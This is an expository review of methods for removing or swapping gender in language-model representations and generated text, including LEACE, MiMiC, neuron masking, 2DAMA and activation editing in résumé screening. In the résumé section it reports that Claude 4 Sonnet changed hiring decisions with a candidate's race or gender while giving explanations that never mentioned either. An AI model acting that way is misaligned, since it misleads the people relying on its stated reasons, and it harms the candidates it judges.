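Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that is correlated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If each biography is represented by only one number, LEACE moves them all to the overall average, which is 0.5 if the groups are the same size. It removes only one direction from a vector of 768 numbers, leaving the other 767.

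A nonlinear classifier can still detect gender when the men's and women's vectors have the same average. If the men's vectors were −1 and 1 and the women's were −3 and 3, both groups would average 0, but a classifier that squared the numbers could separate them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues expect that any edit that stops every nonlinear classifier from detecting gender will also damage the rest of the vector, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated.

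The second edit, MiMiC, swaps gender. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, designed it to give the edited group the same average as the other group and also the same covariance, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. It changes only the source group, here the men, so someone has to know or predict which biographies are about men. With one number, the formula is

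x′ = (target deviation / source deviation) × (x − source average) + target average.

The man's biography at 3 moves to (2/1) × (3 − 2) + (−1) = 1. It was one standard deviation above the average for men, and it is now one standard deviation above the average for women. With longer vectors, a matrix replaces the ratio 2/1.

MiMiC+, the third edit, takes the result of MiMiC and pushes it further in the same direction:

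x″ = x′ + α × (target average − source average).

Avitan and colleagues set α to 2, which moves the biography from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−3) = −5. That is two standard deviations below the women's average, on the side away from the men. (The formula as printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would push the vector back towards the men, but this contradicts the stated aim and the results.)

Singh and colleagues compared LEACE and MiMiC before anyone decoded the vectors. They trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from the vector of a biography, and measured the gap in accuracy between men and women. With vectors from the language model Llama 2, the gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.133 with LEACE and 0.085 with MiMiC, while accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. MiMiC also removed the kind of clustering by gender that Gonen and Goldberg had found in debiased word vectors. After the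 edit, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender, which is what chance would give.

### Erasing gender from the vector, but not from the text

Five native English speakers judged whether each decoded biography was about a man or a woman. The table shows their answers for the original texts and for the edited ones, with 100 judgements in each case.

| Edit | Biographies of | Read as male | Read as female | Unclear |
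|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Women | 11% → 66% | 85% → 26% | 4% → 8% |
| LEACE | Men | 92% → 64% | 5% → 32% | 3% → 4% |
| MiMiC | Women | 3% → 82% | 97% → 17% | 0% → 1% |
| MiMiC | Men | 90% → 9% | 10% → 86% | 0% → 5% |
| MiMiC+ | Women | 12% → 84% | 87% → 16% | 1% → 0% |
| MiMiC+ | Men | 91% → 9% | 9% → 88% | 0% → 3% |

MiMiC swapped gender well, with raters reading 82% of the women's edited biographies as male and 86% of the men's as female. Even a perfect swap might not have reached 100%, because across the whole table raters misread or found unclear between 3% and 15% of the unedited texts. MiMiC+ pushes much harder but added only two percentage points in each direction.

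Erasing gender from the vectors with LEACE rarely produced neutral text. Only 8% of the answers for women's biographies and 4% of those for men's were "unclear". Most of the women became men in the decoded text, and about a third of the men became women.

The erasure nevertheless hid the original gender. After it, the raters read 66% of the women's biographies and 64% of the men's as male, a difference that chance could easily explain, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the new text about the gender of the person in the original. But hiding the original gender does not make a text neutral. A program that flipped a coin for each biography and wrote "he" or "she" throughout would also hide the original gender, but every text it produced would still be gendered.

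LEACE gives men's and women's vectors the same average, but it does not move them towards the vectors of neutral texts. There is no reason to expect the vector of a biography that uses "they" or "this lawyer" to lie where LEACE puts the edited ones. The biographies on which the decoder trained were all labelled male or female, so it usually writes an edited biography as one or the other. It chose male about twice as often as female, although men made up only 52% of the biographies that Avitan and colleagues edited. They do not explain this imbalance. One possible cause is that the decoder first trained on Wikipedia passages, which may mention men more often.

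Some decoded biographies used both genders for the same person. One man's biography had "She focuses her practice" in the first sentence and "Mr. Robinson" in the second. In a woman's biography, "He has helped hundreds of people" came before a sentence about what Diana does for her clients.

A neutral vector therefore does not decode to "person" here, at least with this encoder and decoder. A better approach, based on MiMiC, would be to choose neutral biographies as the target group and move the vectors towards them. The decoder would also need neutral biographies in its training data. Avitan and colleagues could not try this because their dataset has only two gender labels. The output of LEACE might still be usable for adding swapped copies to training data. It resembles the substitution method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, which gives each document a 50% chance of a swap.

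### How a doctor becomes a nurse

The edits also changed the work people did. One original biography describes Barry Wax, a lawyer in Florida who handles "a variety of different issues". MiMiC turned him into Ms. Wax, whose fields include real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After MiMiC+, Ms. Barry practises only family law, and her listed services include child custody and "spousal care", which is not a legal service.

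When Avitan and colleagues edited passages about men to describe women, doctors lost status, and the title "Dr." often became "Ms.". MiMiC replaced one paediatrician's certificate from the American Board of Pediatrics with one from an academy of nurse practitioners. MiMiC+ changed another doctor's qualification from MD to RN (registered nurse).

To see whether such cases were typical, Avitan and colleagues counted words in about 14,500 biographies decoded with and without an edit. In men's biographies, MiMiC+ made "maternal", "nurses" and "parenting" more frequent and "engineer" and "developer" less frequent. In women's biographies, MiMiC made "developer" and "managers" more frequent and "caring" and "classrooms" less frequent.

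The averages explain much of this. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first 1 for "he" and −1 for "she", and the second 0 for a surgeon and 1 for a nurse. If 20% of the men and 80% of the women are nurses, the men average (1, 0.2) and the women (−1, 0.8). The difference between them is (−2, 0.6), which mixes pronouns with professions. The two groups vary equally, so MiMiC just adds this difference. A male surgeon at (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0.6), which is closer to a female nurse than to a female surgeon. MiMiC+ adds the difference twice more and reaches (−5, 1.8), where the second number exceeds the value of 1 for a nurse.

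Erasure has a related problem, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses for image vectors. In the same example, suppose an edited vector contains no information about gender once the profession is known. Nurses then have the average vector a and surgeons the average vector b, whatever their gender. Women average 0.8a + 0.2b, and men average 0.2a + 0.8b. LEACE makes these two averages equal, which requires a = b, so a linear classifier can no longer tell nurses from surgeons.

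He and colleagues proved that when two attributes with two values each are associated, as gender and profession can be, an eraser like LEACE must either remove the linear signal for profession or leave gender readable among people with the same profession. This may be why the bias partly returned in an experiment by Belrose and colleagues. Applying LEACE to biography vectors cut a profession classifier's gender gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors.

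He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each profession, or within each category of whatever else the vectors are meant to represent. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. The same method could help with biographies, because comparing male surgeons with female surgeons would avoid confusing gender with profession. But He and colleagues tested only images, and the method requires a label for everything the edit should leave unchanged.

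### Errors of the edit and errors of the decoder

A wrong fact in the final text can come from either the edit or the decoder. To separate the two, Avitan and colleagues also decoded the unedited vectors. Differences between the original text and this reconstruction come from the decoder, and further differences between the reconstruction and the edited text should come mostly from the edit. The word counts above use the reconstructions as their baseline, so they support the claim that the edits added "maternal" and removed "engineer".

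The decoder does considerable damage even when the vector hasn't been edited. It often changes numbers and places or paraphrases the text. A profession classifier that Avitan and colleagues trained on the reconstructions was 81.5% accurate, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the original biographies, so some information about people's work was evidently lost before any edit.

Perplexity does not reveal this damage. Lower values indicate more fluent text, and the values measured with the language model Mistral 7B were 22.6 for the originals, 18.2 for the reconstructions and between 18.3 and 19.1 for the edited texts. The decoder seems to replace unusual details with more predictable ones, which improves the score, but the person in the biography might not want those details changed.

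The comparison with reconstructions also has limits. One reconstruction gives a doctor's licence number as 67, while the version edited with MiMiC+ gives it as 325, although the number has nothing to do with gender. Moving the vector probably made the decoder produce a different text, in which it had to guess the number again. The edit triggered the error, and the decoder supplied the wrong number. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the edit's effects from the decoder's.

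The raters also compared each edited text with its original for readability. For women's biographies edited with MiMiC, they preferred the original in 71 cases and the edited text in 21. For men's biographies, they preferred the original in 41 cases and the edited text in 44.

With LEACE, raters preferred the original by 55 to 16 for women's biographies and by 52 to 28 for men's. Avitan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LEACE did not make the texts less readable. They tested whether the original won more than half of all 100 comparisons, which counted ties against it. Without the ties, the original won 55 of 71 comparisons for women's biographies, which is clear evidence that the rewriting made the texts worse. Raters also preferred the original's grammar for all three edits in both directions, though about half of those comparisons were ties. Since nobody rated the unedited reconstructions,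 the ratings cannot show how much of the loss came from the decoder.

### The classifier test

As with earlier methods, errors matter less if the new texts serve only as training data. Avitan and colleagues added the edited biographies to the originals and trained classifiers to recognise 28 professions. For each profession, they compared the percentages of men and women that the classifier recognised correctly, and combined the differences:

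gender gap = √(average over professions of (women's percentage − men's percentage)²).

For two professions with differences of 10 and 20 points, the gap would be √((100 + 400) / 2), or about 15.8. Squaring gives large differences more weight.

| Training text | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.42% | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions without an edit | 81.52% | 13.69 |
| Originals without overt gender markers | 85.33% | 11.22 |
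| Originals and LEACE texts | 86.59% | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC texts | 86.12% | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ texts | 85.76% | 10.59 |

All three edits reduced the gap, but removing pronouns and other overt markers of gender reduced it more than LEACE or MiMiC did. Avitan and colleagues write that classifiers trained on the added texts were fairer than those trained without gender markers, but their figures support this only for MiMiC+, by 0.63 points. MiMiC+ also lowered accuracy slightly less than removal did, by 0.66 points compared with about one point. A user would have to decide whether these small gains justify training a decoder and running 20 rounds of correction for every biography, when deleting words takes almost no compute.

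Two more baselines would have helped. One is a set of biographies with gendered words swapped using a word table, which is the obvious simpler alternative. The other is the original biographies together with their unedited reconstructions, because adding edited texts doubles the training data and some of the benefit may come from the extra text alone.

MiMiC+ produced the most stereotyped biographies, yet it led to the smallest gap. This may be because each edited text keeps the original's profession label, so a biography that now describes a registered nurse is still labeled as a physician's. A classifier trained on many such examples would learn to give less weight to words associated with women, including some that do indicate a profession. That would narrow the gap and lower accuracy. Accuracy did fall as the edits became stronger, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

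The decoded texts may be most useful for inspection. An average score shows little of what an edit does to a particular person. Decoding shows that making this lawyer's vector female also moves the lawyer to family law. Avitan and colleagues call their method a lens for this reason. When the texts are used for inspection, the stereotypes in them are evidence about the edit, though decoder errors make that evidence less clear.

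### Replaying a model's random choices

Researchers can also examine an edit without the decoder, by applying it inside a language model as the model generates text and comparing the result with what the model would have written without it. But language models choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solved this by using the same random numbers in both runs.

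Sampling a word from a model's probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each possible word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. Suppose that "engineer" scores 2.0 and "teacher" 1.6, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model writes "engineer". If a gender edit lowers the score of "engineer" to 1.7 and the random numbers stay the same, its total falls to 2.0 and the model writes "teacher". The edit must have caused the change, because everything else was equal.

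For an existing text, the program finds random numbers that could have produced it, then runs the edited model with those numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues did this with continuations of sentence openings from Wikipedia, 500 for each edit. Most were unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should have left them almost unchanged.

Even the most precise edits, which changed a single fact such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome, altered roughly 10 to 15% of the text. Gender steering with MiMiC also changed continuations that had nothing to do with gender. One different word can change the rest of a sentence because the model generates each word based on the earlier ones. The exact figures depend on the assumption that the model's randomness comes from Gumbel noise, and other mechanisms with the same probabilities could give different counterfactual texts.

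Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that reusing the random numbers favours keeping the same words, when the goal is to keep the same meaning. In their method, a classifier first identifies something worth keeping, such as the person's profession. The method then samples several continuations from the edited model and favours those likely to keep the same profession.

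They applied MiMiC to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to turn biographies of men into biographies of women. In a sample of 250, the predicted profession changed in 40% of cases with the method of Ravfogel and colleagues and in 4% with the new method. Both methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so keeping the profession did not undo the change of gender.

The 4% partly reflects the method, because the same classifier selects the texts and measures success. Some of the 40% may be the classifier's mistakes. In one example, a male reporter became a woman with a law degree who edits a weekly column, and the classifier labelled her an attorney.

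The new method kept that reporter a journalist but preserved little else. The original described a man who had founded a news website and helped start a think tank, while the new text describes a Ms. Williams, who works in public television and has reported from "eight continents".

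## Changing a language model's activations while it writes

Changing a language model's activations, the numbers it computes for each word it reads or writes, can also be a way to debias its text. The model then chooses its words as usual, without anyone having to decode a vector back into text. Researchers call this steering.

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the opening "The man performing surgery on a patient is a" to explain the main difficulty. A model may continue with "doctor" partly because of the word "surgery", which is sensible, and partly because of the word "man", which is a stereotype. A fair model should give "doctor" the same high probability when "woman" replaces "man".

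### Removing gender before each word

Liang and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2. Before each new word, the model has a context vector c that represents the text so far. It scores every possible next word w by the dot product of c and the word's own vector, e(w), and turns the scores into probabilities. The method removes gender from the context vector first:

score of w = e(w) · Pc.

To find the projection P, a program trains a linear classifier to predict gender from context vectors and removes the direction that the classifier relied on. It then trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats this several times. Because removing gender can also remove useful context, the method mixes the result with the model's original prediction:

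final probability = α × debiased probability + (1 − α) × original probability.

Suppose the first number in a vector stands for gender and the second for surgery. The context is (1, 1) for the man and (−1, 1) for the woman, "doctor" is (0.5, 2) and "nurse" is (−0.5, 1). If these are the only two possible words, the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.88 for the man and 0.50 for the woman. The projection turns both contexts into (0, 1), which gives "doctor" a probability of 0.73 for both. "Doctor" remains more likely than "nurse" because the projection keeps the surgery component. With α at 0.5, the final probabilities are 0.81 for the man and 0.62 for the woman, so half of the gap remains.

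The method can also set α separately for each word, using a higher value when the likely next words are strongly gendered. It finds gendered words by projecting static embeddings onto a gender direction, which picks out "captain" and "president" for men and "midwife" and "pregnant" for women. By that rule, "he" and "she" should also count as strongly gendered. The method would then remove gender after "The queen laughed because", just when the next word depends on it.

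Liang and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether GPT-2's sentences described people positively or negatively. On one set of openings, the gap between men and women in negative descriptions fell from 0.160 to 0.003. On openings about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, but the gap in positive descriptions rose from 0.004 to 0.012. They also found that correcting only the first gendered word in a text made the rest less biased.

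The projection can only remove the gender cues that its classifiers detect. A classifier trained on template sentences was 91.4% accurate on similar templates but 53.6% accurate on sentences from real text. More varied training data raised its accuracy on real text to only 63.7%.

### Switching off neurons

You et al. edited individual neurons instead of a whole context vector. Each layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per token. You et al. looked for neurons that respond to masculine, feminine or neutral wording. Because neutral wording is its own category, the edits can steer the model toward "they" or "police officer" instead of a point somewhere between male and female.

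They built two datasets with sentences in all three categories. For InclusiveGender, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences per category from a list of gendered terms and their neutral equivalents. Each sentence contains one listed term and at least one matching pronoun. GCGender has 4,176 sentences about people with stereotyped traits. Its gendered sentences already existed, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the neutral versions. Llama's prompt included a small table of substitutions, such as "relative" for "uncle" and "betrothed" for "bride".

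To score a neuron for a category, You and colleagues compare its activations on that category's sentences with its activations on the other two categories combined. They use three measures:

- d = (category mean − other mean) / √((category variance + other variance) / 2)
- Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)), where p and q are the shares of tokens on which the neuron is active, in the category and in the others
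- r = (category mean − other mean) / |other mean|

The first measure, d, is the difference in average activation relative to its spread. The second, Δ, is the difference in how often the neuron is active, and the third, p, is the proportional difference in strength. You et al. rescale the three and combine them into an exclusivity score. They assign a neuron to the category where it scores highest, if it also passes minimum values such as 0.5 for d, 0.7 for Δ and 0.08 for p.

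For example, suppose a neuron is active on 20% of the tokens in feminine sentences and 5% of the tokens in other sentences, with average activations of 0.6 and 0.2 and a variance of 0.25 in both groups. Then d is 0.8, Δ is about 1.56 and r is 2, so it counts as a feminine neuron. A neuron that responds to every job title would not count, because its activations would be similar in all three categories.

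The rewriting starts with an ordinary prompt that asks the model to rewrite a sentence in the target gender and keep its meaning. While the model writes, a program switches off the neurons that belong to the other two categories. For a neutral rewrite, it switches off the masculine and feminine neurons.

You et al. tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Qwen, the first six of 28 layers contained 78% of the neurons found with InclusiveGender and 91% of those found with GCGender. In Llama, the first six of 32 layers contained 47% and 41%. In the first layers, a word's vector contains little information from the rest of the sentence, so many of these neurons may respond to gendered words themselves. If they do, the edit partly resembles a word list stored inside the model, though the later layers still use the whole sentence to choose the wording.

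### More gender control, less certain meaning

Two graduate students judged 200 rewrites made with the prompt alone and 200 made with masking, which is You and colleagues' term for switching neurons off. The students did not know which method had produced each rewrite.

| Judgement | Rater | Prompt alone | Prompt and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gender realised | First | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Target gender realised | Second | 86.9% | 94.4% |
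| Meaning kept | First | 98.0% | 100% |
| Meaning kept | Second | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Both raters saw better gender control with masking, but they disagreed about whether it preserved meaning. The first rater accepted every masked output, so those answers cannot be used to tell good rewrites from bad ones. The second rejected 14.1% of the masked outputs and 6.6% of the others, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. You and colleagues average the two raters' judgments and describe the loss of meaning as minor, which obscures the second rater's result.

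The instructions also set a loose standard, allowing additions and omissions if the general idea survived. In their example, a rewrite could reduce a seminar that "really inspired her and gave her the confidence she needed" to feeling motivated. A rewrite could therefore meet this standard and still get the rate in the prostate trial wrong.

The published examples show what a rater might object to.

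| Original | Target | With masking | Prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fireman rescued the child and carried him to safety. | Feminine | The woman firefighter rescued the girl and carried her out of danger | The firewoman rescued the child and carried her to safety. |
| The fireman rescued the child and carried him to safety. | Neutral | The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety. | The firefighter rescued the child and carried them to safety. |
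| The chairwoman announced her decision to the board members. | Masculine | The man communicated his decision to the board. | The chairman announced the decision to the board members. |

In the first row, both versions change the child's gender as well as the firefighter's. Masking makes this more explicit by turning "the child" into "the girl". In the second row, masking introduces a grammatical error, and in the third, it drops the fact that the person chairs the board. The prompt alone does better on both sentences. Masking helps in another example, where it turns a police officer into "the policewoman" while the prompt alone produces "The police said she".

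### Measuring context with a word list

You and colleagues also counted words automatically, using a list of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. The score for each category is the number of times its terms appear divided by the total number of words. They compared their method with two earlier ways of selecting neurons. LAPE chooses neurons that are active much more often for some categories than for others, and sNeuron-TST chooses the most active neurons for each category and discards any chosen for more than one.

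The table shows Qwen's neutral rewrites of InclusiveGender sentences. The last column gives the length implied by the first two.

| Method | Neutral terms per output | Neutral share | Masculine share | Feminine share | Implied words per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 2.08 | 14.19% | 0.95% | 0.23% | 14.7 |
| You and colleagues | 2.08 | 14.42% | 0.92% | 0.22% | 14.4 |
| LAPE | 2.15 | 20.00% | 0.79% | 0.29% | 10.8 |
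| sNeuron-TST | 1.82 | 17.60% | 2.07% | 0.53% | 10.3 |

The neutral share rose by 0.22 percentage points with the method of You and colleagues, 5.81 with LAPE and 3.40 with sNeuron-TST. But sNeuron-TST produced fewer neutral terms than the prompt alone. Its neutral share rose because its outputs were shorter, and its masculine share more than doubled. The 0.22-point gain also seems to come from slightly shorter outputs, since the number of neutral terms did not change.

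In Llama, the neutral share fell by 0.31 points with the new method, 0.63 with LAPE and 10.42 with sNeuron-TST. Llama's feminine rewrites improved more clearly, with feminine wording rising by 0.89 points. But feminine wording also rose when the target was masculine, from 0.89% to 1.54%. The paper reports this increase as a decrease of 0.65 points, which makes the method look more selective than it was.

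A fixed word list cannot score wording that depends on context. It counts "miss" as feminine even in "I miss the sea", and "host" as masculine even in "Ana will host the meeting". It also counts "members" as neutral but does not include "chair". In the chairwoman example, the neutral rewrite without masking was "The chair announced the decision to the board members", and the one with masking was "The chairperson announced their decision to the board members". Neither reveals a gender, but the first scores 11% because one of its nine words is on the neutral list, while the second scores 33% because three are.

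The count also doesn't track whom a word refers to, so changing the rescued child to a girl improves the feminine score. Like any such count, it doesn't detect leakage.

*PRISM-Δ* (2026), another study of steering, uses a score that does not reward short outputs. In its test, a model replaces the pronouns in a biography with neutral ones. The basic score multiplies the share of "he" and "she" removed by the share of other content words kept. Removing three of four pronouns and keeping 90% of the content gives 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Deleting half the biography would lower the score, but swapping Emory and Houston in the lawyer's biography would not, because every word would still be present.

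### Asking a stronger model

The prompt alone produced the target gender in 85 to 87% of outputs, so masking added about 8 to 14 percentage points. The gain might be smaller with a better prompt. You and colleagues asked for a feminine or masculine "tone" and told the model to avoid gendered terms unless necessary, then to prefer terms of the target gender. The Qwen model was also a base version, without the extra training that makes models good at following instructions. Memory limits kept You and colleagues from testing larger models.

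Comparisons on other tasks tend to favour prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested control over personality, sentiment and features of language. Prompting scored around 3.0 on all three models. On Gemma 2 9B, a common steering method that uses the difference between two average activations scored 2.76 for broad instructions but only 0.07 for the most specific ones. The score for a trained steering vector fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72. The study did not test changing one person's gender while leaving everyone else's unchanged, which is also a specific instruction.

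One explanation, from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), is that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and common steering methods fail to reproduce this. In the chairwoman's sentence, "chairwoman" and "her" need to change but "decision" does not. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a steering method to imitate prompting by calculating a separate strength for each token. It outperformed other steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

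Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan computed a single fixed direction from pairs of biased and neutral sentences and added it to the activations of Gemma 3 4B while it wrote replies to sexist statements. All 47 replies they examined began with "People of all gender identities". "Girls are bad at science" became a claim that such people "can excel in STEM fields", which at least contradicts the stereotype. But "Boys are careless" became "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which extends the insult to everyone. Although the edit acted on contextual activations, it replaced "girls", "boys" and "women" with the same phrase every time, as a substitution table would.

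Some researchers now prompt a strong language model to do the whole edit. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus changes every sign of a person's gender, including names inside email addresses. For neutral versions, it uses "they" and shortens first names to an initial. Claude Sonnet then compares each rewrite with the original, and Opus tries once to correct any that fail this check.

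Prompted models make their own mistakes, though. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 texts as journalism or humour, without mentioning gender in the prompt. When a text used "he" or "she" for its main character, the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. Without such pronouns, they often added a gender that matched the stereotype, so one social worker became "the nice lady". They also assumed that couples were straight. Eli Thompson, who cooked dinner for "the husband", became a woman waiting for "her husband". Mr. Jackson, a neighbour the writer called "they", became a whole family, "the Jacksons", an error that a count of gendered pronouns would miss.

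Those two models are now old. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) studied animal characters in children's stories across 23,800 responses from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the characters, 57% had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. When the models did give a character a gender, it was male about 95% of the time, an imbalance that a high neutral score would hide.

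Gendered grammar adds to the difficulty. *MORPHOGEN* (2026) tested how well 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters could rewrite first-person sentences in the opposite gender in French, Arabic and Hindi, and found significant gaps in their ability.

Prompting a language model to swap gendered words can also be too expensive. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) needs a gender-swapped copy of every response a model produces during training. It makes these copies using a word list with a few rules for "her", such as changing it to "him" after "gave" and to "his" in most other places. According to the paper, a language model could handle names and keep track of people, but the method doesn't use one because it would be expensive and might introduce new changes. Another advantage of the word list is that applying it twice restores the original text.

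None of these studies compares masking with prompting a strong model on the same sentences. Prompting a capable model is the obvious first choice for anyone who just wants a rewritten sentence. Masking is more useful for finding where a model encodes gender, which was a large part of what You and colleagues set out to do.

### Separating stereotypes from facts

Internal edits may also help when nobody has asked for a rewrite, because they can reduce a model's stereotypes in everything it writes. They must still preserve factual gender, which *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) illustrates with two sentence openings. A model should favour neither "he" nor "she" after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should clearly favour "he" after "The king laughed because".

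Their method, 2DAMA, changes the model's weights once, before it runs. The edited layers then produce activations with less stereotype in them, so the effect resembles steering without any extra work while the model writes. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on sentences about 219 professions that have a stereotype but no gender by definition, and record the activations.
2. Do the same with 13 pairs that have a gender by definition, such as "king" and "queen".
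3. Find the directions in the activations that vary with gender, and measure how closely each follows the stereotypes and the facts.
4. Erase the directions linked to stereotypes, using a version of LEACE, but keep any whose link is below a small threshold.

This can work because factual gender is concentrated in a few directions, while stereotypes are spread thinly over hundreds. In one layer of Llama 2 13B, the program erased 712 directions and kept 12.

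The separation is far from clean. In each edited layer, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the measured stereotype signal, but also 54 to 69% of the factual signal. To see the effect on the model's predictions, Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted the formula

P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype score + b × factual score + constant,

in which people had rated each word from −1 for female to 1 for male on both scores. A good edit makes a small and keeps b large. The third row for each model gives the result of a simpler edit, which uses LEACE without trying to protect factual gender.

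| Model | Version | Stereotype (a) | Fact (b) | b / a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | Simpler edit | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | Simpler edit | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |

In Llama 2, 2DAMA halved the effect of stereotypes but also cut the effect of factual gender by 36%. A word that is male by definition raised "he" over "she" by 32 percentage points before the edit and by 21 after it. In both models, 2DAMA preserved more factual gender than the simpler edit did, but also more of the stereotype. In Llama 3, the simpler edit separated stereotype from factual gender better (last column). Much of the difference may therefore be that 2DAMA makes a weaker edit rather than a more selective one.

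Limisiewicz and colleagues proved that removing the stereotype signal leaves the factual gender signal intact if the two lie in separate directions and are independent of each other given the activations. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in a real model, because the line between fact and stereotype is often vague and depends on context.

The loss matters for translation, where "doctor" must become either "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin" in German. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited a translation model and measured how accurately it chose the gender of job titles in Czech. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and unstereotypical cases fell from 26.3 points to 18.0, but the gap between men and women grew from 2.1 to 14.6. With a higher threshold, which preserves more information about factual gender, the gaps were 22.4 and 7.2 points.

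### When "runway" changes its meaning

Context can also carry bias into words that have nothing to do with gender. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that a text-to-image program drew a fashion runway for "a businesswoman on a runway" but an airport runway for "a businessman on a runway".

To find the cause, they generated images from the contextual vector of "runway" alone. The same difference appeared, so "businesswoman" had changed the vector of "runway" before the program started to draw. A substitution table that swapped "businesswoman" and "businessman" would leave the word "runway" unchanged, but the program would still interpret it differently.

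Kaplan and colleagues corrected the image by replacing the vector of "runway" with one computed from the word alone. The businesswoman then appeared at an airport. This repair in effect uses a static embedding for "runway", and it works here because the word alone happens to suggest an airport. For the prompt "a model in an evening gown on a runway", the same repair could remove the context that indicates a fashion runway.

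## Résumés with names and pronouns removed

In the runway example, a word about a person changed how the program interpreted another word. A model can also do the reverse and infer who a person is from a detail such as a college, so deleting names and pronouns may not prevent bias when it makes a decision about that person. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this by removing explicit identifiers from résumés, adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network, and asking language models whether to interview the candidate.

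To suggest a Black candidate, the résumé listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black. To suggest a White candidate, it listed Georgetown University, which is in Washington like Howard, or Emory University, which is in Atlanta like Morehouse. The rest of the résumé stayed the same.

This experiment measures a model's decisions, and its college cues are mainly about race. It is relevant to gendered text because a model that infers race from "Howard University" could infer gender from a hobby in the same way. Editing the model's activations might block such inferences without anyone having to list the cues. But because the model answers only "Yes" or "No", the experiment cannot show whether the edit would keep generated text fluent and accurate.

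### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks also ran a version that tested gender, using names and pronouns in 111 real résumés for information technology jobs. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With short prompts, the instructions seemed to work. Mistral Small 24B recommended interviews for Black candidates only about 2 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumé.

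They then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture. Mistral's gap grew to almost 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points, also in favour of Black candidates. Gaps between men and women were usually smaller and favoured women. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

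Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Gemini's racial gap disappeared when the prompt required brief reasons before the answer, but returned at about 7 points when it also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, yet none of its explanations mentioned either. In one pair of résumés, its stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her skills from government work were transferable. One of its stated reasons for rejecting Todd Baker, who had the same career, was that he had worked mostly for the government.

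### Moving every résumé to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the bias with affine concept editing, which changes a model's activations as it reads. They used it on four open models, because developers of closed models don't give outsiders access to activations. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and average the activations for each group.
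2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, then rescale the whole vector to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find each group's average position along u. The midpoint between the two positions is b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, set the position of every activation along u to b.

For an activation v, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

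Suppose one group's average position along u is 4 and the other's is −2, so the midpoint is 1. If a résumé's activation is (3, 5), where the first number is its position along u and the second stands for everything else, the edit changes it to (1, 5). An equally qualified candidate at (−4, 5) also moves to (1, 5), so the model can no longer distinguish them. The program makes this change for both race and gender, in every layer and at every token.

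Setting the position to 0 instead of the midpoint worked on two of the models in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Neuron masking, which also sets values to 0, may carry a similar risk.

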